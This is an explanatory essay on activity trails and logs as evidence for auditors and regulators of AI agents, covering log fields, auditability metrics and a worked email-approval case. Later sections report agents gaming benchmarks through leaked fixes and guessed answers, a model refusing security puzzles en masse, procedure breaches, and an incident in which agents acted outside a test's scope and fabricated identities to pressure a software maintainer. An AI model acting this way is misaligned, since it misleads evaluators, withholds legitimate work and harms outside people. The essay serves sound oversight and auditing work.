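# Activity trails as evidence for outside auditors and regulators of AI systems

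## What is an activity trail, and why would a regulator want one?

An activity trail is the set of linked logs about one piece of work. It lets a reader follow the work from the first request to the final result, across all the people, AI systems and software tools that took part. A log is a file in which a single program records events in time order, such as the messages a mail server has sent. Companies keep logs mostly so that their engineers can find faults. An auditor or regulator may want them as evidence of whether an AI system performs as its maker claims, operates safely and treats people fairly.

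The need is most obvious with AI agents. An agent is an AI model that somebody sets to pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code runner or an email account. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give a typical case. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. Somebody now has to find out what the agent did, whether it broke a policy and who was responsible. In most deployed systems, Nian and colleagues argue, nobody could answer with confidence. (Their own measurements count security flaws in six open-source projects, which is only indirect evidence about record-keeping.)

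### How an agent works, and where people come in

An AI model on its own only turns text into more text. The software that runs the agent, called the harness, passes text to the model, carries out the tool calls in the model's output, and usually writes the log. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The harness combines this request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the user's machine to form the prompt. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, in this case a command that prints the current README. The harness runs the command, appends the command and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt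 back to the model, which can now use the README's contents to choose its next step. The loop repeats until the model produces a final message, such as "I added a diagram", instead of another tool call. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Every tool call passes through the harness, so it is the natural place to keep a transcript, the log of one agent's run with its instructions, messages, tool calls and results. The prompt is a poor record because when it grows too long for the model to read, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items representing the conversation, including an encrypted block. The closing message is also inadequate. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it changed on the user's machine, so an auditor who read only "I added a diagram" would not see that code.

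People take part in the loop at several points. Someone sets the task and may have left standing instructions in a file weeks earlier. Codex also gives the model rules on when to ask the user's permission before running a command, so a person can approve or refuse a step. The user can respond to the finished diagram with a correction (in Bolin's example, that it lacks the bike shed), and the loop starts again with that correction at the end of the prompt. A user may also edit the README by hand while the agent works, and that edit doesn't appear in any tool call.

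*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) divides interactions into two classes, one for prompts and approvals and the other for tool calls and delegation to other agents, and says an audit has to link the two. It is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the Internet's technical standards, and has no formal standing there.

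### One entry in a log

The invented entry below comes from the email case. Most of its fields follow a format that *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposed to the same standards body.

| Field | Value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 4 March 2026, 14:07:31 UTC | Puts events in order and lets a reader match them with other logs, such as the mail server's |
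| Session | S-2291 | Identifies the run, so that a reader can gather all its entries |
| Entry | 48 | Identifies this event within the run |
| Parent | 47 | Points to the event that led to this one, here an employee's approval |
| Contributor | AI, model version 3.1 | Identifies who acted; the other possible values are human, mixed and unknown |
| Type | Tool call | Separates actions from messages, approvals and system events |
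| Tool and input | send_email; to customer 1187; attachment refund_letter.pdf | Preserves the exact request that the model made |
| Result | Mail server accepted the message | Preserves what came back from the tool |
| Previous hash | 9f3c…a1 | Holds a short code that the harness computed from entry 47, so that a later change to entry 47 leaves a mismatch |

Real formats differ in the details. Codex, for example, keeps the tool call and its result as separate items with a shared identifier. The hash comes from a different proposal, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). Its core fields also include identifiers for the dataset and the deployment, so that a reviewer can tell which version of a system was running where. Much of this was already common practice under other names. Birkholz and colleagues match their fields against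 existing rulebooks, including SOC 2, a set of criteria that auditors use to examine service companies. SOC 2 already covers who acted, what they did and when.

An auditor learns from entry 48 that the model requested this email at a particular second, just after an employee approved something. The entry does not show what the letter contained or what the employee had on screen when approving it. The auditor has to get those facts from other entries, or from the mail server and the file store.

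### Auditing, monitoring and testing

Kühlewind and Birkholz define the purpose of auditing as proving, after the fact, what happened during an interaction, and they leave real-time use of the same records out of scope. This distinguishes auditing from two other ways of checking an agent that companies already use.

Before release, testers can read the agent's code and settings and try it on tasks they choose, but they cannot see what it will do with a real customer's file six months later. During a run, a person or program monitoring the agent can stop an email before it is sent. After that, an auditor has to work from whatever records survive and, as Nian and colleagues stress, cannot recover evidence that nobody captured.

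Nian and colleagues argue that even good monitoring doesn't remove the need for auditing, because the monitor's decisions themselves need a record. A blocked action needs an explanation, and an action the monitor allowed may turn out to be harmful. Even a perfectly behaved model leaves an outsider with nothing to check if the system keeps no logs.

The same software can do both jobs. Aegis, a tool from the same research group, intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer, and it keeps a signed record of each call. In the group's tests, it blocked all 48 attacks, wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The researchers chose the attacks themselves, so blocking all of them is weak evidence of how well Aegis would block new ones. The short delay, though, suggests that keeping such a record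 need not slow an agent noticeably.

Explaining a model's internals is also a separate task. Interpretability researchers study the computation inside a model to understand how and why it produces an output. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020), a 59-author report on how AI developers could make verifiable claims, treats interpretability and audit trails as two different mechanisms. An auditor with a perfect trail knows the order of events but may still not know what caused them. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own design, which leaves people to work out causes and responsibility.

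### Who reads a trail

The first people to read an activity trail usually work inside the company. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot answers mortgage questions. A customer follows its guidance, and the bank's underwriters later say the product never suited the customer's income. Compliance staff want to know which version of the model was live that day, which instructions and settings it ran with, who approved the launch and whether anyone pushed through an emergency fix. In many firms these facts are scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and email threads. A trail would put them in one sequence, although the staff would still have to interview colleagues and study the detailed logs to learn why this customer got bad advice.

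In their second, more complicated case, a vendor builds an assistant that drafts doctors' visit notes, and a health system starts using it. Regulators would call the vendor the provider and the health system the deployer. Follow-up on abnormal test results then starts to arrive late. The patient safety office needs its own records and the vendor's records of training and evaluation. It also wants to know how often clinicians accepted drafts with almost no edits, so the review covers the doctors' conduct as well as the software.

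A company may hire an outside auditor voluntarily or because a rule requires it. The auditor typically has the narrower job of testing whether a claim the company makes is true. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) explains why this needs a third party. A company cannot publish its users' private data, but it can show the data to an auditor, who then vouches for the claim or releases a summary without names. The paper acknowledges that people must then trust the auditor instead of the company, and adds that auditors need strong incentives to report accurately and that failing an audit must have real consequences.

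Regulators want to know whether a company followed the rules, and they need the answer in a form they can compare across companies. In finance, laws already require that a payment can be attributed to a person or firm and shown to be authorised. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that an ordinary log that records only "payment executed" does little to meet this requirement, because it does not link the payment to anyone's request or approval. The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic logging.

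A court has to decide between parties who blame one another. For example, a traveller might ask an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody will refund. Any of the three agents may be at fault, and each of the companies behind them has a reason to dispute the others' logs. The origin of a record therefore matters to the court as much as its contents. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that an agent's own record is useful to its operator but cannot by itself stop a party from later denying what happened.

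### Where the idea came from

The term comes from accounting, where an audit trail is the chain of documents that links a figure in a company's accounts to a ledger entry and then to an invoice or receipt. An auditor can follow the trail to check the figure instead of taking the bookkeeper's word for it.

Aviation supplied the other model. Larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). Early recorders kept the time, navigation data, the position of the aircraft's control surfaces and the pilots' movements of the controls; modern ones track more than 1,000 quantities. Road vehicles now carry a simpler version. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) reports that a typical aircraft recorder keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may keep as little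 as 30 seconds.

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka applied the idea to robots. They proposed that every robot and autonomous system should continuously record its sensor readings and relevant internal states, so that investigators could establish how and why it had caused an accident. They argued that the public was unlikely to trust such machines without this transparency. Under the 2022 draft standard, data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Each recorder must hold the name and contact details of a responsible person. The standard also includes a field for the robot's decisions and the reasons for them, but this field is optional, as are most of the operational fields.

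*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) held that the internal states recorded by such a device would let an investigator discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". That is plausible for a robot whose designers wrote its ethical rules as a separate component with readable states, but the large language models behind today's agents have no such component. Later trials of the black box had more modest aims. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), by Winfield, Webb and colleagues, volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot, and other volunteers investigated it by interviewing the victim and witnesses and comparing their testimony with the recorder's data.

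In 2020, Brundage and colleagues called for audit trails for AI in general. They wrote that AI systems lacked traceable logs of the steps in their design, development and operation, which left nobody accountable for later claims about them. They cited flight recorders as a precedent and asked standards bodies to develop audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI and publish them free of charge. More than a year later, Avin and colleagues still found no standards that covered the range of AI applications.

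These proposals gave much of their attention to how developers build and release a system. Even the 2026 scheme of Ojewale and colleagues mainly follows a model through training, evaluation, approval and deployment, and Nian and colleagues object that it has no events for an agent's tool calls, retries or delegated tasks. The omission mattered less when AI systems mostly answered questions. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice reads the answer before acting on it, and can at least notice when it looks wrong. An agent deletes files, sends messages and makes payments itself. It may take hundreds of steps between human checks and may pass part of the job to an agent at another company. If nobody watched those steps, people can reconstruct them only from records.

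By 2019 more than 80 organisations had published principles for ethical AI, but readers had little means of telling which organisations followed them. Avin and colleagues argued in 2021 that developers could earn trust by supplying reliable evidence of what they and their systems do. The case for outside access to those records rests on this argument, and the activity trail is the most ambitious version of the idea. A full record is meant to let outsiders check a system without trusting its maker, although the maker's own software usually writes the record.

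## What must a log contain before a claim can be checked against it?

Advice on logging usually lists things to record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, recommends that developers of agents capture inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. An auditor, however, starts from a particular claim or rule and needs to know whether the log contains enough to settle it. Even a very large log may lack a detail that the rule depends on.

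### Five things an auditor needs from a record

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor hopes to reach. They argue that a defensible verdict has five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each part needs its own kind of evidence, so they define five dimensions of auditability.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | Main metric |
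|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context did it happen? | Lifecycle phase coverage: the share of the run's phases, such as retries, approvals and hand-offs, that appear in the record |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the agent complied? | Structural policy decidability rate: the share of rules that the record can settle either way |
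| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: the share of policy-relevant actions with a full responsibility chain, from the tool or agent that acted back to the person who asked |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Integrity strength: a four-level scale from no protection to digital signatures |

A log can do well on four of these and fail on the fifth. Suppose a log records that an agent queried a customer database but keeps neither the query nor the data returned. The action counts as covered, but nobody can reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues therefore add a second metric, record fidelity, the average share of the necessary fields that the log keeps for each recorded action. If an agent takes ten actions and the log records each one but keeps only the tool's name out of the five fields needed to reconstruct it, coverage is 100%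 and fidelity is 20%.

A log can omit context even when every entry is detailed. In the example of the agent whose email disclosed something it should not have, the log might describe the customer query and the sent email in full but omit the steps between them: the agent tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent changed the wording, and an employee approved the second version. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from one in which the agent worked around a block. The share of missing phases is only a rough measure of how much context is lost, because a missing phase may be one step long or a thousand, so the framework also measures the total length of the gaps.

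Policy checkability fails when a log describes actions and phases well but lacks a field the rule depends on. One of the framework's sample rules forbids an agent from contacting an outside network after reading a certain class of data, unless the data has been cleaned first. A log of every file read and network call can't be used to check this rule if it doesn't mark which files held that class of data.

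Responsibility attribution fails when one agent hands a task to a second agent, which calls an outside service through a third-party add-on, and the log names only the second agent. A log is at level 0 on the integrity scale if the operator's staff can edit it without leaving a trace, as in an ordinary database table, even if its entries look perfect. At level 1 nobody can delete or reorder entries, at level 2 hashes link each entry to the one before, and at level 3 signatures let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it.

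An auditor who has only the log can't calculate coverage of actions, phases or responsibility chains, because these metrics compare the log with what actually happened in the run. An action missing from the log is also missing from the auditor's count of actions. Nian and colleagues concede that their phase metric cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never took place from one that nobody recorded. These three coverage metrics therefore suit a test, in which researchers know what the agent did, better than an investigation after the fact. The decidability rate is more useful to an outsider, who can calculate it from the rules and the log alone.

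In the framework, a run counts as auditable when its record meets a chosen threshold on each of five dimensions. The paper gives no guidance on where to set the thresholds and reports no measurements of all five dimensions on any one deployed system.

### Why one missing field can defeat a whole class of rules

A structural policy is a rule that a program can check mechanically, such as "this tool requires the user's prior approval". Checking a log against such a rule has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the question is undecidable from the log. Nian and colleagues show, as the framework's main formal result, that if a rule needs a field that is missing from every entry that could be relevant to it, the outcome is always undecidable, however many events the log holds.

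An auditor can determine whether a rule was followed only if they can recover every field the rule needs from the relevant log entries, including entries for approvals as well as actions. More entries in the same format add no new kind of field, so they cannot make up for one that is missing.

A log that omits recipients can't be used to check any rule about them, such as a ban on writing to competitors or a requirement to use internal addresses for medical data. For example, suppose an agent may send letters only to the address the customer has on file, and its log records only the time, the tool and the word "success" for each of a million letters. The log would look the same whether every letter went to the right address or every letter went to the wrong one.

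Nian and colleagues say this is "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their definition of a decidable rule. The definition is stricter than some rules need. If a rule requires each email to be both encrypted and approved, a log that shows an unencrypted email establishes a violation even if it has no approval field. So the result holds for fields on which every possible verdict depends. In practice, whoever designs the log should still first write down the rules that people will want to check.

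*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm for checking incomplete logs. It treats each fact that a rule mentions as true, false or unknown. It checks what it can from the log and returns the rest as a smaller rule, for people to apply when more information arrives. Garg, Jia and Datta studied the 84 clauses that govern the sending of patient information in the privacy rule under HIPAA, the American health-records law. They estimated that software could check every condition in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. In the other 43, more than a fifth of the conditions would need human input. For example, a hospital may send a deceased patient's records to the police if it believes the death was suspicious, and a program cannot determine that belief from a transmission log.

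Fields can also be missing for the more ordinary reason that logging guidance doesn't require them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, recommends that systems log the number of tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes) but makes the message history opt-in. In the convention's own example, the arguments of a tool call are part of that history. A system can therefore follow the convention and log the exact number of tokens in each response without recording where an email was sent. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lists seven minimum items for an audit record. These include the agent's identity, the tool, the action requested and the time, but not the action's arguments.

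There is little evidence on how common such gaps are. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) scored four agent records on twelve fields, such as the exact model version, the tool permissions and any errors. None had enough evidence to earn the top verdict. The scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 out of 1, and the highest went to an example that Solozobov had built by hand. Four records are too few to show what is typical, but two of them show how an average can hide which evidence is missing. A coding agent's record and a web-research agent's record both scored 0.458, but the coding record identified no scorer or monitor, while the web-research record had gaps in its messages and tool calls, so an auditor could check different claims against each. Solozobov proposes that the headline score should be the lowest score among the properties a claim needs, since plenty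 of evidence about tool calls cannot make up for having none about permissions.

A required field helps only if someone fills it with something useful. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) introduced one fault into each of 164 copies of three invented decision records. Software that checks a record's format rejected every copy with a required field deleted and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, the scope, the limits and the route of appeal were all blank. Format checks also cannot detect whether a record is false. Brandes then examined 25 real statements that online platforms had submitted to a European Union database to explain why they restricted content or accounts. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked its grades, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain.

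### Turning a statement into an auditable claim

A claim can be too vague to check even when the log is adequate. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims published by 12 AI developers and found that an outsider could check only 21% of them using just the information released with each claim. The main reasons for failure included ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of test procedures, and lack of access to the setting in which the developer ran the test. The claims were mostly about models, so the figure doesn't show how many claims about agents' logs can be checked, but vague wording makes those hard to check too.

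Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, extends the five-dimension framework from single actions to claims about many actions. A claim is auditable, on this account, when four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, including its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and the writer of each one;
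- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test before anyone opens a log. The test adapts a step from the international standard ISAE 3000, under which an accountant asked to vouch for a statement first considers whether suitable criteria exist and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable. Zhao adds the names of the log's writers to the test because an auditor's trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. Fixing the decision rule in advance also stops either side from choosing a convenient standard after seeing the evidence.

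An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action in some period met a policy. The claim is *supported* when the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each action conformed. It is *contradicted* when the records establish that at least one authenticated action in scope broke the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as an approval, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. Otherwise the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

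### A worked case: "a person approves every external email"

Zhao applies the method to an imaginary firm whose agent reads one folder of documents, summarises them and sends them by email. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". That statement doesn't specify the period, the policy version, the source of evidence, or whether clicking "OK" in a chat window counts as approval.

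The auditable version of the claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an address outside the firm between 1 and 31 March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email must be covered by a grant, a permission that the firm's authorisation server issues as a signed digital token. The grant must list the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the agent sent the email. A permission that the agent obtains on its own behalf doesn't count. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them together.

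This claim is narrower than the firm's original sentence because it does not cover April or emails without attachments. A customer who later reads that an auditor "supported" the claim would need to know that.

Three records bear on the claim, each written by a different system. The agent writes its own log, the authorisation server logs the grants, and the mail gateway, through which every external email must pass, logs deliveries and itself calculates the hash of each attachment. The auditor must match each of the agent's deliveries to a grant. Zhao considers this task under five states of evidence.

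In the first state, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It allows the agent to email any domain, although the task involves a single outside lawyer, and it includes an approval step. The auditor can learn from this what the agent could do, but the configuration doesn't record what the agent sent in March, so the auditor can't tell whether the claim is true.

The second state includes all three logs for one email, which the agent sent on 4 March. At 10:02:11 the server logged that a user named Alvarez had approved a grant for a particular recipient and attachment. The agent's log entry three seconds later identifies that grant. At 10:02:15 the gateway logged delivery to the same recipient, and the hash it calculated matches the approved attachment. Together, these three separately written records show that the email complied with P-7. Verifying the claim for all of March still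 requires the same match for every other delivery.

Then, on 6 March, an email went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface under Alvarez's account, but doesn't identify a grant. The gateway logged the delivery, and the server's log contains no grant that covers it, so the records now contradict the March claim.

That verdict depends on the server's log being complete for the whole period when someone could have issued a grant for the email. P-7 allows people to approve emails in advance, so a log complete only for 6 March might miss a valid grant from the day before.

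The chat confirmation does not change the result, because P-7 requires a grant and the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation. The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues likewise states that a local confirmation is not authorisation by itself, and that the software must tie it to a grant from the server. Alvarez may well have meant to send this exact email to this address. The contradiction concerns the policy and does not establish what Alvarez intended or whether anyone is legally responsible.

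In the fourth state, the claim is undecidable because records are missing. For another email, the agent's log names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link the entry to the other logs, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. No surviving record contains a grant, but one may have existed, so an auditor would be wrong to report a violation. Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping. The loss could also matter for the press email. If someone could have approved that email during the missing hour, the contradiction would no longer hold.

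Finally, the agent's log arrives, and its signatures and hash chain pass verification. The gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log has entries for only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or someone at the firm may have been using the agent's account. No grant covers this email either, but the claim concerns only what the agent sent, so an auditor can't tell whether the email violates the claim until another record identifies the sender. The gateway could have provided that record if it had logged which program connected to it.

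Across all five states, the press email alone decides the March claim. Without it the answer would be undecidable.

### Why one exception is enough, and thousands of matches may not be

The difference arises because the claim covers every email. One confirmed violation makes it false, even if records for other emails are missing. To support the claim, the auditor must rule out a violation anywhere in the month. Suppose the gateway logged 200 of the agent's emails and the auditor matched 199 to valid grants. If no usable record survived for the last one, the claim would remain undecidable, because that email could be a violation.

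Even 200 matches out of 200 would be enough only if the auditor had reason to think that every email passed through the gateway. The definition of support therefore requires evidence of both coverage and conformity. Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that the audited party's own log can never provide the evidence of coverage.

An accountant might find this severe, because financial auditors use samples and a threshold below which errors do not matter. Zhao deliberately leaves both out. A firm that finds "every" too strict could instead claim that at least 99% of its emails met the policy. That claim would still be true if one email in 200 violated the policy, but the auditor would still need to know the total number of emails.

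The verdicts also create an incentive to keep poor logs, because excellent logs could contradict a firm's claim, while poor ones can only leave it undecidable. Whether firms benefit from poor record-keeping depends on how a regulator or customer responds to an undecidable verdict. A regulator could place the burden on the firm and bar it from making claims it cannot support. Zhao leaves the question of who should bear the uncertainty for discussion, but insists that an undecidable verdict come with the name of the record that would have settled it, so the regulator knows what to demand next time.

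### Six claims that companies commonly make

Zhao sets out the evidence for six typical claims in the same way. The "independent record" in the table is one that neither the agent nor the team running it writes.

| Claim | Records needed | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Identifiers from the run for the model, its tool definitions and each control, such as the approval step, matched to the versions in force | Whether documentation of the model covers the controls around it |
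| "Every external action is logged." | An entry for each action with its arguments, compared in both directions with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether some action bypassed every recorded path |
| "A person approves every external transmission." | A user-approved grant from the authorisation server that covers each action and its arguments and was valid at the time | What the approver understood; legal responsibility |
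| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy's text and version, plus the records of actions and approvals above | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures and hash chain, checked against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds; an independent record to test completeness | Whether the log is truly tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
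| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | The version tested; results for each data source beside a trivial baseline; a repeatable run | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment or data source |

Of the claims a company might want to make, the one about policy P is the hardest to settle from a log. A program can check whether an email had an approved grant. Checking whether the attachment contained something that would identify a customer requires interpreting what the content means, and Nian and colleagues list rules of this kind as an open problem.

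The last claim is a test result for a tool that detects over-privilege, which means giving an agent more permissions than its task needs. Zhao reruns a public benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations and shows why a single score is poor evidence that such a tool works. The benchmark measures F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. A set of five detection rules scored 0.654 overall, while flagging every configuration as over-privileged scored 0.601. The rules' scores on the six data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, and on two sources they did slightly worse than flagging everything. On one source, a rule that looked only at the order in which a configuration listed its tools scored a perfect 1.000, which reflects how the data was assembled rather than any ability to spot excess permissions. A buyer would therefore learn almost nothing from an accurate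 overall score about how the tool would perform on their own agents.

The benchmark run is real, but Zhao constructed the email case's records for teaching, without running any agent, and says that nobody on the project tested the method. In a real firm, staff might disagree about which version of a policy applied, and the auditor might wait weeks for another team's export. The paper also comes from largely the same research group as the five dimensions, so it adds little independent support for them. Zhao does describe a suitable experiment, in which researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete fields or whole logs, and measure how often auditors reach the right verdict, how often they wrongly report a contradiction, and how long each check takes.

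## What could a full log show about performance, safety and ethics?

An accurate, complete and detailed log can show an auditor how an agent earned its test scores and whether it broke a rule, but not how it would behave in situations it never encountered. To judge fairness, the auditor also needs facts about the people affected, which an agent's log may not contain.

### How an agent earned its score

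Companies usually support claims about performance with a benchmark score, which is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that the agent passed. An auditor who has only the score can't tell how the agent passed those tasks or why it failed the others.

In 2025 Jerome Wynne and Cozmin Ududec of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined 6,390 transcripts to explain one set of scores. Nine models had each made ten attempts at each of 71 security puzzles, in which an agent must hack a simulated system to find a hidden string of text. The newest models solved 55% of the puzzles at least once. Wynne and Ududec read a sample of failed runs, counted messages and tool calls across all the transcripts, and had a language model label the messages in a smaller set.

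The message counts alone revealed a serious fault. About 30% of one model's transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model typically submitted this apology through the answer tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The benchmark counted these refusals as failures, so the score didn't show whether the model could solve the puzzles.

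Sometimes the task itself is broken. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied 13 models on an airline customer service benchmark and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. When these tasks were excluded, the average chance that an agent would succeed five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

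Removing the flawed tasks was bound to raise the average, because agents almost never passed them five times in a row (the two averages imply a rate of about 1.6%). Removing any set of very hard tasks would have had a similar effect. The researchers checked each flawed task by hand, and another team had already reported many of the same errors, which is better evidence that the tasks were at fault.

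An agent can also pass a task without having the skill the task is meant to test. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They then used a language model to check 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks against written criteria. In eight runs on a web-research benchmark, the agent came across the official answers online. In at least two of those runs it carried on without using them, which a reader could learn only from the transcript. Another benchmark asks agents to reproduce published results by running the original code. One agent couldn't complete the runs and guessed the answers from how such methods typically behave, which the benchmark would record as a success if the guesses were right.

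The transcripts also showed that agents met an obstacle outside their control, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. The fourth benchmark's official agent turned out to have real test questions among its worked examples. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with that agent and had to discard the results.

People checked samples of the flagged runs and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags, depending on the benchmark. They did not measure how many cases the language model missed, so the counts of shortcuts may be too low.

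Shortcuts became much more common in some later models. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 runs that had earned full marks. They counted a run as a violation only if the transcript showed that the agent had knowingly taken a specific shortcut that affected the grade or was meant to. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, agents often found the official fix in the project's git history, the record of changes to its code.

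| Developer | Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A buyer who saw only that Fable 5 had passed these 49 tasks would have badly misjudged its skill at repairing software. The rate fell from 67% to 11% even on the 36 tasks that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both passed, so the fall in the newest models is not simply a result of their passing fewer tasks. However, Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the git history or the internet, so some of the differences may come from the test conditions.

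Even a detailed transcript of an agent's run can omit what the grading software did. *BenchShield* (2026) reports attempts to game the score in 314 of 456 runs, but the ordinary records almost never showed whether an attempt had reached the score calculation. To find out, an evaluator must log the grading software as well as the agent.

### Results that need no trail

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. This is their reply to the objection that only outcomes matter, so an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen route has still succeeded. The reply is convincing for software repair, because an agent that copied the official fix from the git history will have nothing to copy when the bug is new.

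The objection is right when people want the result itself and can check it directly. Suppose an agent writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, and proof-checking software verifies every step. The proof is correct whether the agent found it by insight, by copying or after a million failed attempts. People still have to make sure that the software checked the theorem they meant. They need an activity trail only for other claims about the proof, such as that the agent found it without human help or that it cost $200.

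Most work falls short of this standard because the available checks are incomplete. A software test covers only the cases its writer thought of. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the software's maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass a widely used coding benchmark.

### Forbidden actions and near misses

For safety, a complete log is most useful for showing whether an agent did something forbidden or skipped a required step, including in runs that ended well. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines 32 runs in which GPT-5 earned full marks on airline tasks but an automated reader flagged a breach of procedure. Closer analysis confirmed 30 of the flags. In some runs the agent offered compensation that the airline's policy did not allow, and in others it never carried out a cancellation or transfer that the customer had confirmed.

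These breaches differ greatly in severity. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) counts 449 instances in which an agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. This often has no effect on the customer. In 11 other instances, an agent did arithmetic without the required calculator, and an error could cost someone money. An auditor who reports only the total number of violations would tell a regulator little about how much harm they could cause.

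Failures differ just as much, but a benchmark gives the same zero to an agent that stops and asks for help as to one that misspends the customer's money. In the transcripts that Kapoor and colleagues collected, one agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget.

Logs are especially valuable for near misses, because a failed attempt may leave no damage for anyone to report. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security test in July 2026 with seven models and 122 runs. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions that were outside the test's scope and directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that several cases had come close to causing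 it.

This activity went on from 25 to 28 July before anyone at AISI noticed. Staff began to investigate only when network monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a service that hides where internet traffic comes from. They then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading. The transcripts let them reconstruct what had happened, but nobody had been reading them during the test, so they had not helped prevent it.

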